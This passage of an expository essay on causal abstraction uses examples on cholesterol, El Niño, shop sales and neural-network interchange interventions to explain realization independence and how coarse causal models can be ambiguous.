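1. Use observational data to sort the states into observational classes.
2. Choose one state from each class, impose it, and measure its effect.
3. Merge the classes whose representatives have the same effect.

Suppose each of the four images came in a thousand versions, with the bars in different positions. The experimenter could test one version of each image instead of all 4,000, though each test would need enough trials to estimate a probability. *Causal Feature Learning* (2017), an overview of the method, lists this reduction in experimental effort among its aims.

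Step 2 is necessary because the observations only provide groups that an experimenter can treat as units. Nobody could tell from the middle column of the table that a blank screen and a vertical bar have the same effect. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) therefore overstates the theorem when it describes it as proof that causal groupings "can be learned from observational rather than experimental data".

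Even that can fail if we change one number in the example, so that the volunteer presses with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4 when there is a tone and no horizontal bar. The vertical bar alone and the horizontal bar alone now have the same observed probability of a press, 0.5, so they fall into one observational class. But imposing the vertical bar gives 0.3 and imposing the horizontal bar still gives 0.65, so an experimenter who tested one and assumed the other had the same effect would be badly wrong.

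The theorem sets such cases aside as having measure zero, but whether they do depends on which distributions are considered. The 2014 and 2015 papers consider all the probability distributions that share a given observational partition, and state that almost all of them have a causal partition that coarsens it. Taken literally, this is too strong. Once the two bars have the same observed probability, their effects are equal only if the two remaining probabilities, here 0.1 and 0.8, are also equal. So among distributions in which the observed probabilities match, equal effects would be a coincidence.

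A later version, which *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) attributes to a 2017 paper by Chalupka and colleagues, avoids the problem by holding fixed the causal partition and a second partition that reflects how hidden common causes influence the states. States with different effects then almost never have the same observed probability. If two states do have the same observed probability, one can reasonably infer that they have the same effect, provided one thinks real classes are more likely than exact coincidences. Faithfulness is the same kind of assumption about effects that cancel, and Chalupka and colleagues point out the close connection.

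Near-coincidences are a more practical worry than exact ones, because they do not have measure zero. If the changed number were 0.49, the theorem would apply, but telling 0.49 from 0.50 takes roughly 20,000 observations of each image. With less data, the two bars would still end up in the same class.

### Recovering El Niño

Winds along the equatorial Pacific normally blow from the east. They push surface water towards Indonesia, and cold water rises to replace it off South America. During El Niño this circulation weakens, less cold water rises, and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite phase, with more cold water than usual. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defines El Niño as a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in one stretch of ocean, the Niño 3.4 region. Other definitions have used other regions and averages. Chalupka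 and colleagues reasoned that if El Niño is more than a convention, a method that uses only the relationship between winds and sea temperatures should find it.

The data covered 1979 to 2014 and came from a reanalysis, which fits a climate model to all available measurements and uses it to fill the gaps. They included 13,140 maps of the east–west wind near the surface and as many of sea surface temperature. Each map was a grid of 9 by 55 values for the band within 10 degrees of the equator. The wind map was the detailed cause, and the temperature map for the same week was the detailed effect.

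Estimating a full probability distribution over such maps is very hard, so they took a shortcut:

1. They trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map. Its output approximates the average temperature map that goes with a given wind.
2. They clustered the wind maps into four classes by these predictions, rather than by how similar the winds themselves looked.
3. For each temperature map, they measured the distance to its near neighbours among the maps that occurred with each class of wind. A short distance means that similar temperatures are common with that wind. This gave four numbers per map.
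4. They clustered the temperature maps into four classes by these four numbers.

Step 2 can wrongly group two winds that have the same average outcome but different distributions of outcomes. For example, it could put a wind that always occurs with normal temperatures in the same class as one that occurs with El Niño half the time and La Niña the other half. Chalupka and colleagues judged this less risky than trying to estimate the distributions.

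They chose names for the resulting classes after looking at them. The wind classes describe how the wind differs from its average. "Cold" and "warm" refer to the waters off the American coast. The table gives the probability of each temperature class for each wind class.

| Wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly on the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly on the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
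| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The names El Niño and La Niña fit reasonably well. In the El Niño class, about three quarters of the maps showed the Niño 3.4 region more than 0.5°C warmer than normal for the time of year. In the La Niña class, about 85% showed it more than 0.5°C colder than normal, and about half showed it more than 1.5°C colder. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many maps in the El Niño class showed it more than 1.5°C warmer, the threshold for a strong episode, with over half in one place and about a quarter in another.

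Two comparisons suggest that the result depended on the relation between wind and sea temperature. When the researchers shuffled the maps in time, so that winds were no longer paired with the right temperatures, all four wind classes gave the same probabilities and no temperature class resembled El Niño or La Niña. *K*-means, a standard algorithm that groups maps by how similar they look, isolated the two phenomena less well, even with up to 16 clusters. However, the sample is smaller than it seems, because the maps are overlapping weekly averages and El Niño occurs every three to seven years, so 36 years contain only about five to twelve cycles.

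### From observed classes to causes

The table contains observed probabilities, so we cannot conclude from them that El Niño would develop a quarter of the time if someone could impose westerly winds on the equator. Winds change the sea's temperature, but the sea also changes the winds by altering the air pressure above it, so some of the association may run from sea to wind. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they have proved the Causal Coarsening Theorem only for systems without feedback.

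Yet they also claim the theorem guarantees that two winds in the same class have the same effect on the temperature class, so that nothing like the mixing of HDL and LDL can occur. Their caveat about feedback undermines this claim, and so does their choice of the number of classes, which they call "rather arbitrary". When they allowed more classes, the algorithm divided the El Niño and La Niña classes into smaller, nested ones, so the maps in the original classes were not all alike even in their observed relation to the wind. For future work, they propose a better test: imposing different winds in a detailed climate model and seeing how the simulated sea responds. Imposing several winds from the same class would test realization independence directly.

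Even with perfect experiments, the temperature maps in the El Niño class might not all have the same consequences, because they are grouped as effects of the winds, which make them about equally probable. Most people care about El Niño as a cause of droughts, floods and poor fishing. Finding out whether it has a uniform effect on, say, Australian rainfall would require regrouping the temperature maps by the rainfall that follows from each. Some climate scientists distinguish several types of El Niño that all satisfy NOAA's definition. If these types affect Australian rainfall differently, "El Niño" is an ambiguous cause of drought there, even if it describes well what winds do to the sea.

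### When two causal models agree

Causal feature learning deals with one cause and one effect. A scientific model usually has more variables, and we may want to know whether the whole of a high-level model agrees with a more detailed one. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues give an exact definition of such agreement. It uses two functions. The realization map τ now applies to complete states, so it takes a state of all the low-level variables, effects included, to a state of all the high-level ones. A second function, ω, takes each low-level intervention to a high-level intervention. Each model also comes with a list of allowed interventions. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention *i*,

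τ(P_low under do(*i*)) = P_high under do(ω(*i*)),

where τ applied to a probability distribution means the distribution of high-level states that results.

One can picture this as a square, with the low-level model before any intervention at the top left. Moving right means intervening, and moving down means coarsening. For a gas, going right and then down means changing the motions of the molecules and then working out the new temperature and pressure. Going down and then right means describing the gas by its temperature and pressure, and then heating it in the high-level model. In an exact transformation, both routes lead to the same distribution, and mathematicians say the square *commutes*. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) uses the same idea in a framework that starts from probabilities instead of equations.

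The definition puts two further conditions on ω. Every allowed high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it describes something that could be done. And if one low-level intervention adds something to another, the corresponding high-level interventions must be related in the same way. Suppose *X*₁ is always 1, *X*₂ varies, and the high-level variable is their sum. Setting *X*₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting *X*₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. This violates the second condition because the second low-level intervention adds to the first, but setting the sum to 0 contradicts setting it to 1.

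The equation implies realization independence for any two interventions that ω maps to the same high-level intervention. If ω(*i*) = ω(*i*′), the right-hand side is the same for both, so the left-hand side must be too. Total cholesterol does not satisfy the equation, because both ways of producing Medium cholesterol would have to correspond to do(TC = Medium), and a high-level model can assign only one probability of heart disease to that intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore suggest that ambiguous manipulations result from inexact transformations.

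They also prove that averages can meet the condition. Suppose we measure the wind at two sites and the sea temperature at two others. In this invented example, each unit of wind at the first site adds 2 to the first temperature and 1 to the second, and each unit at the second site adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. Winds of 4 and 0 then add 8 and 4 to the temperatures, while winds of 0 and 4 add 4 and 8. The average wind is 2 in both cases, and the average temperature rises by 6 in both, because a unit of wind has the same total effect, 3, at either site. If wind at the second site added only 1 to each temperature, the average temperature would rise by 6 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the effect of setting average wind would be ambiguous, as it is for total cholesterol.

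### Hiding disagreement in the probabilities

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformations are too easy to find. Suppose a model of a gas and a model of an election each allow only one intervention, which is to do nothing. Suppose also that each model gives probability 1 to a single set of background conditions, and so to a single state. If τ maps every state of the gas to the actual result of the election, the election model is an exact transformation of the gas model. A similar map in the other direction makes the gas model an exact transformation of the election model.

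A failure of realization independence can also be invisible in the overall probabilities. Suppose half of patients get heart disease at Medium cholesterol only if their LDL is high, and the other half only if their HDL is high. Half get ill either way, so total cholesterol could pass a test based on overall rates, as in the example of patients who would survive only by dieting or only by exercising. But in a population where 80% of patients are in the first group, high LDL would make 80% ill and high HDL only 20%.

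Beckers and Halpern therefore define a series of stricter relations, each building on the one before. They call a complete setting of the background variables a *context*. In this example, a context would be a particular patient.

| Relation | What it adds | When two realizers of a value must have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The square commutes for one probability distribution | When both are allowed and ω treats them as the same, in probability |
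| Uniform transformation | It commutes for every distribution over contexts | Under the same conditions, but in every context |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω, and every high-level state has a realizer | When both are allowed and have the same high-level counterpart |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Nobody can leave out an intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention is possible | When both have the same high-level counterpart |
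| Constructive τ-abstraction | Each high-level variable summarizes its own group of low-level variables | Always |

A uniform transformation rules out the example with two kinds of patient. The square has to commute for any mix of patients, including a population made up of copies of one patient, so no patient's outcome can depend on the realizer. VanderWeele and Hernán call this stronger condition the assumption of no multiple versions of treatment.

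But ω can still be chosen so that causally different models agree. Beckers and Halpern describe two small models that amount to the following. In the first, a switch controls a lamp, and the only allowed intervention is to set the switch. In the second, the switch and the lamp are unconnected, and the only allowed interventions are to set both on or both off. If ω translates "switch on" as "switch and lamp on", the two models always agree, and each is a uniform transformation of the other, even though the switch causes the lamp to light only in the first.

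In a τ-abstraction, τ determines ω. To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention, we list the states that it leaves possible, apply τ to them, and look for a high-level intervention that leaves exactly the resulting states possible. With the switch and the lamp, τ changes nothing, so "switch on" can only correspond to "switch on", and the disagreement appears. With cholesterol, setting HDL high and LDL low leaves open only whether the person is ill, so its counterpart is do(TC = Medium), as it is for setting HDL low and LDL high. If both interventions are allowed, they must have the same effect, whatever the probabilities.

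One can still avoid realization independence by restricting the list of allowed interventions. Strong abstraction removes this option by including every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart. For total cholesterol, this means every combination of HDL and LDL, so realization independence applies to all the realizers. Constructive abstraction extends this to every variable in the model by requiring that no two high-level variables share components. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful relation in practice, and conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from minor technical conditions.

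Their examples show what goes wrong when high-level variables share components. Suppose a high-level model describes an object by its kinetic and potential energy, and a low-level model by its mass, speed and height. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, since speed and height can still vary, so the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the square does not commute. In another example, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half of a 100 by 100 image and another counts those in the left half. Because the halves overlap, the counts can differ by at most 2,500, so setting one restricts the other. This violates Woodward's independent fixability, and replacing the two counts with a single count for the combined region fixes the problem.

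### Restricting the interventions

Beckers and Halpern save the energy model by allowing only interventions that set mass, speed and height together, or set none of them. How much is lost through such a restriction depends on which interventions it excludes. In the average-wind example, the allowed interventions set the wind at both sites at once. Setting the wind at only one site does not determine the average, so that intervention has no counterpart in the high-level model and could not contradict it. Rubenstein and colleagues restrict interventions in this way in each of their three main applications, and Beckers and Halpern find that all three are constructive abstractions.

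Leaving out a realizer because its effect differs from the others is a much larger concession. Suppose the only way to bring people to Medium cholesterol is a diet that gives them low HDL and high LDL, and we allow only interventions that set cholesterol. Medium then has one allowed realizer, so do(TC = Medium) leads to heart disease with probability 0.8, and total cholesterol qualifies as a τ-abstraction. We must exclude even the empty intervention, which leaves people alone, because some people naturally have Medium cholesterol through the other realizer. Beckers and Halpern also drop the empty intervention to make one of their examples work.

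Such a model may be enough for a clinic with one diet, and it resembles the local claims that Woodward allows. Stating how much the realizers' effects differ would be more informative, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxes the exact definitions for cases where two models match only roughly. But a rough match would not help the clinic if someone invented a drug that raised HDL. For patients with Low cholesterol, the model would predict that the drug doubles their risk of heart disease, from 0.4 to 0.8, when it would actually reduce the risk to 0.1.

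## Averages and totals: assuming a distribution over realizers

A clinic with only one diet can use a model in which Medium cholesterol has one realizer, but most coarse variables can change in several ways. A researcher who wants to keep such a variable can define its effect as an average over its realizers. This requires a distribution over them, and researchers disagree about where that distribution should come from.

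### Averages without a definite effect

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give an example with four variables. *X*₁ causes *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ causes *X*₂, with the equations *Y*₁ = *X*₁ and *X*₂ = *Y*₂. Suppose we model only the average of the two *X*s, written *X̄*, and the average of the two *Y*s, written *Ȳ*. Raising *X̄* by 1 means adding a total of 2 to *X*₁ and *X*₂, which one can do in many ways:

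| Change in *X*₁ | Change in *X*₂ | Resulting change in *Ȳ* |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| −2 | +4 | −1 |

The direction of causation between the averages also depends on which components someone can change. Someone who can change only *X*₁ and *Y*₁ will find that *X̄* affects *Ȳ* and not the reverse, while someone who can change only *X*₂ and *Y*₂ will find the opposite. If people always change both components of an average equally, each average affects the other by 0.5 per unit, so the coarse model contains a causal loop that the detailed system lacks.

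Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that causal direction can depend on which actions are available. They propose defining causation relative to a list of elementary actions. *X* causes *Y* if every action on the list either changes *X* and preserves the relation between *X* and *Y*, or leaves *X* alone and changes the relation. In one of their examples, a player can swap a red ball in an urn for a blue one or the reverse, and can also add or remove red balls. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but preserves the total, while adding or removing red balls changes the total but not the number of blue balls. So the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead, red would cause blue. They admit that this dependence on the available actions may be worrying, but see no way around it when nobody can settle the direction by looking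 at how the system is built.

### Confounding that depends on the realizers

The choice of realizers can also determine whether a relation looks confounded. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two identical shops that each sell two products. In this version, with invented numbers, product 1 costs €10 and product 2 costs €2. Weekly sales of the two products are independent and have the same variance. Both owners want to know how total sales affect revenue.

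In the shops' records, each extra sale goes with €6 of extra revenue, because in a week with unusually high sales, each product accounts on average for half of the excess. In general, with prices α₁ and α₂ and sales variances σ₁² and σ₂², the figure is

(α₁σ₁² + α₂σ₂²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Owner A sets total sales to a target by reproducing the mix of products from a randomly chosen past week with that total. This also brings in €6 per extra sale. Owner B leaves product 1 alone and adjusts the advertising for product 2 until the total reaches the target, so every extra sale is a sale of product 2, worth €2. Owner B's result disagrees with the records, so Owner B concludes that something confounds sales and revenue, while Owner A concludes that nothing does.

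Zhu and colleagues define confounding between coarse variables as this kind of disagreement, where P(*Ȳ* | *X̄* = *x̄*) differs from P(*Ȳ* | do(*X̄* = *x̄*)) for some value *x̄*. On this definition, both owners are right about their own interventions. In Owner B's case, sales of product 1 act as a confounder because they raise both total sales and revenue in the records, but the advertising does not change them.

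The choice of realizers can also hide confounding in the detailed system. Suppose tourists buy both products and also pay to use the shop's car park, so that each extra sale in the records goes with €7 of revenue, part of it from parking. If the owner raises sales in an experiment and five eighths of the extra sales are of product 1, revenue also rises by an average of €7 per extra sale, since 10 × 5/8 + 2 × 3/8 = 7. The experiment then agrees with the records on average, even though all of its extra revenue comes from the products.

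### Drawing realizers from the population

Owner A's method is an example of what Zhu and colleagues call the *natural micro-realization*. It draws realizers with the probabilities they already have among cases with the chosen high-level value:

P(*X* = *x* | do(*X̄* = *x̄*)) = P(*X* = *x* | *X̄* = *x̄*).

They prove that if nothing confounds the detailed variables *X* and *Y*, then under this choice nothing confounds the coarse variables either. The proof resembles VanderWeele and Hernán's argument that the BMI survey's figure was the effect of assigning methods in the proportions already found. A researcher can therefore calculate the averaged effect from the records without a detailed causal model. For Medium cholesterol, the averaged effect is the survey's heart disease rate of 0.61.

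Zhu and colleagues accept that the result depends on context, since the same intervention has a different effect in a population with a different mix of realizers. They mention equilibrium thermodynamics as an exception, where the microstates have the same distribution whether someone has set the macroscopic variables or merely observed them.

The natural micro-realization also need not be the most likely one in practice. Suppose each shop sells an average of 300 units of product 1 and 100 of product 2 per week, so the average price is €8. If the company expands into a country with the same buying habits, sales of both products rise by the same percentage, and each extra sale brings in €8 on average. The natural micro-realization gives €6, because it depends on how sales fluctuate from week to week, not on the average mix of products. Zhu and colleagues use the case of a new country to show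 that the intervention that avoids confounding may not be the easiest to interpret.

When the detailed variables are confounded, it matters whether someone imposes the realizers or just waits for them to occur. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns that if setting an aggregate means waiting until its components happen to add up to the right value, confounding can be mistaken for a causal effect. For example, sunny weather raises both ice-cream sales and sunburn. Sunburn is therefore more common on days with high sales, but selling the same amount of each flavour on a rainy day would not increase it.

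### Rare events

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, use the natural micro-realization to make sense of explanations such as "the river flooded because the rain was heavy". They turn each measured variable into a yes-or-no event. Let *B* be 1 if rainfall *X* is at least 100 millimetres and 0 otherwise. Then do(*B* = 0) is ambiguous, because 99 millimetres would cause almost the same flooding as 100, and 5 millimetres would cause none. They therefore draw the rainfall from its usual distribution on the chosen side of the threshold:

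P(*Y* | do(*B* = *b*)) = Σ P(*X* = *x* | *B* = *b*) × P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)).

Most days have far less than 100 millimetres of rain, so "no heavy rain" normally means an ordinary day. When an intervention covers several variables, the value of each is drawn separately.

They then score an explanation by how much less surprising it makes the event:

score = 1 − log P(event | do(cause)) / log P(event).

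If a flood has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on a typical day and 1 in 2 after heavy rain, the score is 0.9. In a linear example with no confounding and a correlation of 0.5 between cause and effect, the yes-or-no model exactly reproduces the detailed model's probabilities. If the cause is more than three standard deviations above its mean, it scores above 0.8 as an explanation of any effect no larger than one would predict from it.

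The method is less accurate when the model omits a confounder. In another of Haghighat and Janzing's examples, with a story added here, a machine is in test mode half the time. A valve is always open in normal operation but open only 1% of the time in test mode, and an alarm sounds if the valve is open in test mode. Forcing the valve open makes the alarm sound half the time. A model that omits the mode predicts that the alarm will sound only about 1% of the time, because when the valve is open without being forced, the machine is almost always in normal operation. Their solution is to include the mode as context, even though test mode is not rare.

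### Equal weights

If population frequencies seem too dependent on circumstances, a researcher can give every realizer the same weight. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, do so in a method for finding coarse variables. They look for a summary *T* of detailed variables *X* that keeps as little information about *X* as possible while preserving control over an outcome *Y*. The method minimizes

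I(*X*; *T*) − β × I_c(*Y* | do(*T*)),

where I(*X*; *T*) is the information that *T* contains about *X*, I_c is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* from intervening on *T*, and β sets how much control is worth relative to compression.

One of their examples relates four possible mutations in a mouse gene to body mass. Wild-derived mice are lighter than laboratory mice and also have different mutations. A purely statistical summary might therefore keep a mutation that is common in wild-derived mice but has no effect on body mass, while the causal version would discard it.

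To calculate the effect of *T*, Simoes and colleagues need what they call an *intervention decoder*, which gives the probability of each realizer *x* when someone sets *T* to *t*. They derive it by Bayes' rule from the encoder *q*(*t* | *x*), the probability that state *x* receives the summary value *t*, and a prior *p*\*(*x*) over interventions on *X*:

*p*\*(*x* | *t*) = *q*(*t* | *x*) *p*\*(*x*) / Σ *q*(*t* | *x*′) *p*\*(*x*′).

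The effect of do(*T* = *t*) is the average effect of the realizers with these weights. In practice they use a uniform prior, so if each state has only one summary value, all its realizers count equally. For Medium cholesterol, the choice of distribution makes a large difference:

| Realizer distribution | Share with low HDL and high LDL | Rate of heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Natural micro-realization | 73% | 0.61 |
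| Equal weights | 50% | 0.45 |
| A diet that mostly raises HDL | 20% | 0.24 |

Equal weights depend on how finely one divides the realizers, though not on the population. If a researcher splits the combination of low HDL and high LDL into two subtypes with the same risk, its weight rises from one half to two thirds and the rate rises from 0.45 to 0.57, even though the patients have not changed. Zhu and colleagues note a similar problem for continuous variables, where "spread evenly" is undefined until someone chooses a scale.

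### Causal emergence

Equal weights are also central to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of *causal emergence*, presented in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017). Hoel argues that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a detailed one. He measures causal information by *effective information*, the number of bits that a system's current state gives about its next state when the current state is set at random, with every state equally likely.

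Suppose a system has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, it moves to one of those seven at random, and from state 8 it always stays in state 8. Its effective information is 0.54 bits. If we group states 1 to 7 as *A* and call state 8 *B*, then *A* always leads to *A* and *B* to *B*, so the coarse description has 1 bit of effective information.

Realization independence holds here, since all seven realizers of *A* have the same effect. But the gain comes entirely from giving *A* and *B* equal probability, which raises the weight of state 8 from one eighth to one half. If that weight stays at one eighth, the coarse description also has 0.54 bits.

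In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee argue that Hoel's coarse variables can be seriously ambiguous, and that the uniform distribution is not part of the system under study. The ambiguity shows up if we change the example so that state 1 leads to state 8 half the time and otherwise behaves as before. The detailed description then has 0.57 bits and the coarse one 0.81, so Hoel's measure still favours the coarse one. The coarse description implies that *A* leads to *B* about 7% of the time, but the true figure is 50% if someone sets the system to state 1, and zero if they choose any other realizer of *A*. Eberhardt and Lee also object that the result can depend on whether one omits a variable before or after coarsening the model.

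Renzo Comolatti and Hoel report in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that more than a dozen other measures also show causal emergence. This is evidence that causal emergence is not peculiar to effective information, but it does not remove the ambiguity, because a measure that averages over realizers can give a high score to a variable whose realizers have quite different effects.

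### The abstract invariance condition

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) build coarse models by grouping variables and then grouping their values. In a study of restaurant meals and BMI, for example, a scientist might combine grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein into calories, using the formula 4*C* + 9*F* + 4*P*. Ten grams of fat then has the same value as 22.5 grams of protein, 90 calories.

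This is safe only if the two have the same effect on BMI. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, by the same two researchers, calls the general requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. Two detailed states with the same high-level description must have the same effect on every high-level variable that depends on them, whatever the background circumstances. The condition applies to each individual case, as does the assumption that a treatment has only one version. Xia and Bareinboim observe that people usually take the condition for granted and can rarely check it. Any method that compresses data violates it if the lost information affects a later variable.

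Their *projected abstractions* do without the condition. The part of a variable that the coarse description leaves out becomes a hidden random influence on whatever the variable affects. Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. At the first company, 80% of customers with a cheap plan have plan 1, compared with 20% at the second. The effect of do(plan = cheap) then depends on the company:

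- at the first, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74;
- at the second, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The weights are again population frequencies, but they are now calculated separately for each value of the variable's causes. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, under this interpretation of a high-level intervention, they can construct a coarse model that agrees with the detailed one on every question the coarse model can express.

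This approach requires a more complicated graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. The coarse model also needs an arrow directly from the company to approval, because someone who knows only that a plan is cheap can still learn from the company's name which cheap plan it probably is. If a hidden factor influences both the company and the plan, the coarse plan variable and approval also become confounded.

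The same problem arises in biology when researchers measure a gene's activity as a total over many cells. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) considers variables where *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*. Holding *Y* fixed removes the association between *X* and *Z*, but holding the total of *Y* fixed may not. Suppose *Z* switches on in a cell only when *Y* exceeds 8. Two cells with *Y* at 0 and 10 have the same total as two cells with *Y* at 5, but *Z* switches on only in the cell at 10. The total of *X* may then help to predict *Z* because it carries information about how *Y* is distributed among the cells. If the relations are linear, the problem disappears, because each unit of *Y* contributes the same amount to *Z* in every cell. Revenue in the shops is also linear in sales, but total sales don't determine it, because a sale of product 1 contributes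 five times as much as a sale of product 2.

### Measuring the error of a coarse model

One can also measure how wrong a model is instead of building an average into it. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers and colleagues treat some error as normal in science, since even the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases. In an approximate abstraction, intervening and then coarsening can give a different result from coarsening and then intervening, and the error is the distance between the two results.

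A model's prediction for a high-level intervention can have a different error for each realizer. To combine these errors, Beckers and colleagues use *intervention distributions*, which assign probabilities to the low-level interventions that could carry out each high-level one. Suppose a model predicts a heart disease rate of 0.61 at Medium cholesterol. It is off by 0.19 for people with high LDL and by 0.51 for people with high HDL. Its average error is 0.28 if the realizers are weighted as they occur in the population, but 0.45 if they are weighted for a diet that mostly raises HDL. A model that predicts 0.45 is off by 0.35 for both realizers, so it has a larger average error in the population but a smaller maximum error. Which model is more accurate therefore depends on which interventions matter.

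Zhu and colleagues doubt that practitioners could agree on such weights when there are many detailed variables. They add that a distribution over low-level interventions may produce the intended high-level value only on average, while individual interventions miss it. For example, a policy meant to raise GDP by 2% might raise it by 1% in some cases and 3% in others.

The order in which one samples interventions can also affect the weights. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes two procedures. One draws a high-level intervention and then low-level interventions compatible with it. The other draws a low-level intervention and applies τ to find its high-level counterpart. If the first draw is uniform, the first procedure selects Medium cholesterol a third of the time, since it is one of three values, while the second selects it half the time, since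 two of the four combinations of HDL and LDL produce it. A model that is wrong only about Medium will therefore look worse under the second procedure.

### Using an average in a new setting

An averaged effect predicts the mean outcome of many interventions whose realizers occur with the stated probabilities. It does not predict a particular patient's risk, which at Medium cholesterol is either 0.1 or 0.8, not the average of 0.61. It also becomes inaccurate when the probabilities change. If the effects of any two realizers differ by at most *r*, and a share *d* of the probability moves from some realizers to others, the average changes by at most *r* × *d*. For heart disease at Medium cholesterol, *r* is 0.7, so reducing the share with low HDL and high LDL from 73% to 20% lowers the average by 0.37. If *r* were 0.02, even a complete change of realizers would change the average by at most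 0.02. The distribution therefore matters less when realization independence holds approximately.

Recording what determines the realizers can also help. Xia and Bareinboim's insurance model gives separate results for each company, so it still works if their market shares change. If the companies are equally large, as the example first specifies, cheap plans lead to approval half the time. The paper instead reports 0.596, which is correct if the first company has 70% of the customers. But if the first company withdrew plan 2, its approval rate with cheap plans would rise from 0.74 to 0.9, and the coarse model could not predict this.

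Interventions are often meant to produce changes of this kind. *Lost in Aggregation* points out that people frequently estimate causal effects because they want to do something outside the range of what they have observed. A new drug is useful partly because it changes cholesterol in a way that ordinary diets do not, so the population's mix of HDL and LDL is of little use for predicting the drug's effect. The natural micro-realization may not exist for such an intervention. For example, a shop that has never sold more than 500 items in a week has no records from which to sample the mix of products for a week with 1,000 sales.

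## A network that adds three numbers: interchange interventions

In an artificial neural network, every lower-level variable is a number that researchers can read and overwrite, whereas nobody can choose the momentum of every molecule in a tank, and even a new drug gives a doctor only rough control over HDL and LDL. Researchers can therefore test realization independence directly in a network, by giving a high-level variable the same value through different realizers and comparing the outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general method for such tests and illustrates it with a network that adds three digits.

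### Activations and alignments

A neural network calculates its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron has an *activation*, a number calculated from the activations in the layer before. Training adjusts these calculations until the outputs are right, so nobody decides what a particular activation stands for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

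Suppose a network takes three digits *x*, *y* and *z* and outputs their sum. It might first add *x* and *y* to get *S* and then add *z*. We can't tell from its outputs alone whether it does, because a network that first added *y* and *z*, or added all three digits at once, would give the same outputs.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher has to say where in the network *S* is. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm to a location, meaning a set of neurons, together with a realization map τ from the activations there to the variable's values. In the network that Geiger and colleagues use for their proof, the middle layer has three neurons:

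*h*₁ = *x* + *y*, *h*₂ = *z*, *h*₃ = *x* + *y*, and the output is *h*₁ + *h*₂.

The right alignment for *S* is *h*₁. The third neuron, *h*₃, always has the same activation as *h*₁, but it does not affect the output. Many researchers look for a variable by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts the variable from the activations. A probe would predict *S* equally well from *h*₁ and *h*₃, so distinguishing them requires an intervention.

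### One interchange intervention

An interchange intervention on *S* has three steps:

1. Run the network on a *base* input, such as (7, 1, 6). The output is 14.
2. Run it on a *source* input whose first two digits sum to 5, such as (1, 4, 9), and record the activations at the location aligned with *S*.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones and let the later layers continue from there.

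If the alignment is right, the output of the third run is 5 + 6 = 11. Replacing *h*₃ instead would leave the output at 14.

Now take (2, 3, 0) as the source. Its first two digits also sum to 5, so the output should again be 11. In the algorithm, both sources correspond to the same intervention, do(*S* = 5), so the predicted output when *z* = 6 is the same for both. The three-neuron network meets this prediction automatically, because both sources give *h*₁ the value 5. But a location in a trained network may contain hundreds of activations, and (1, 4) and (2, 3) may produce quite different states there. Each state is a realizer of *S* = 5. The hypothesis is true only if all the realizers have the same effect on the output, a condition called realization independence. Six pairs of digits sum to 5, so there are up to six realizers, or up to 60 if the state at that location also varies with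 *z*.

If the swap gives the predicted output for every source and every base, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, the strictest of the relations that Beckers and Halpern defined. Geiger and colleagues prove this only for a τ that covers the states the network produces on inputs in the data set. Even one of these states can be unusual in combination with the rest of the base run.

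A location can also pass the test without containing the sum. Suppose the network stores *x* and *y* there as two separate numbers and adds all three digits later. A swap then carries over both of the source's digits, and the output is still 11. *S* summarizes two components, as total cholesterol summarizes HDL and LDL, but unlike with cholesterol, only the total affects the outcome. Passing the test therefore shows that the rest of the network responds only to the sum, though the network may not have calculated it yet.

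### What an average hides

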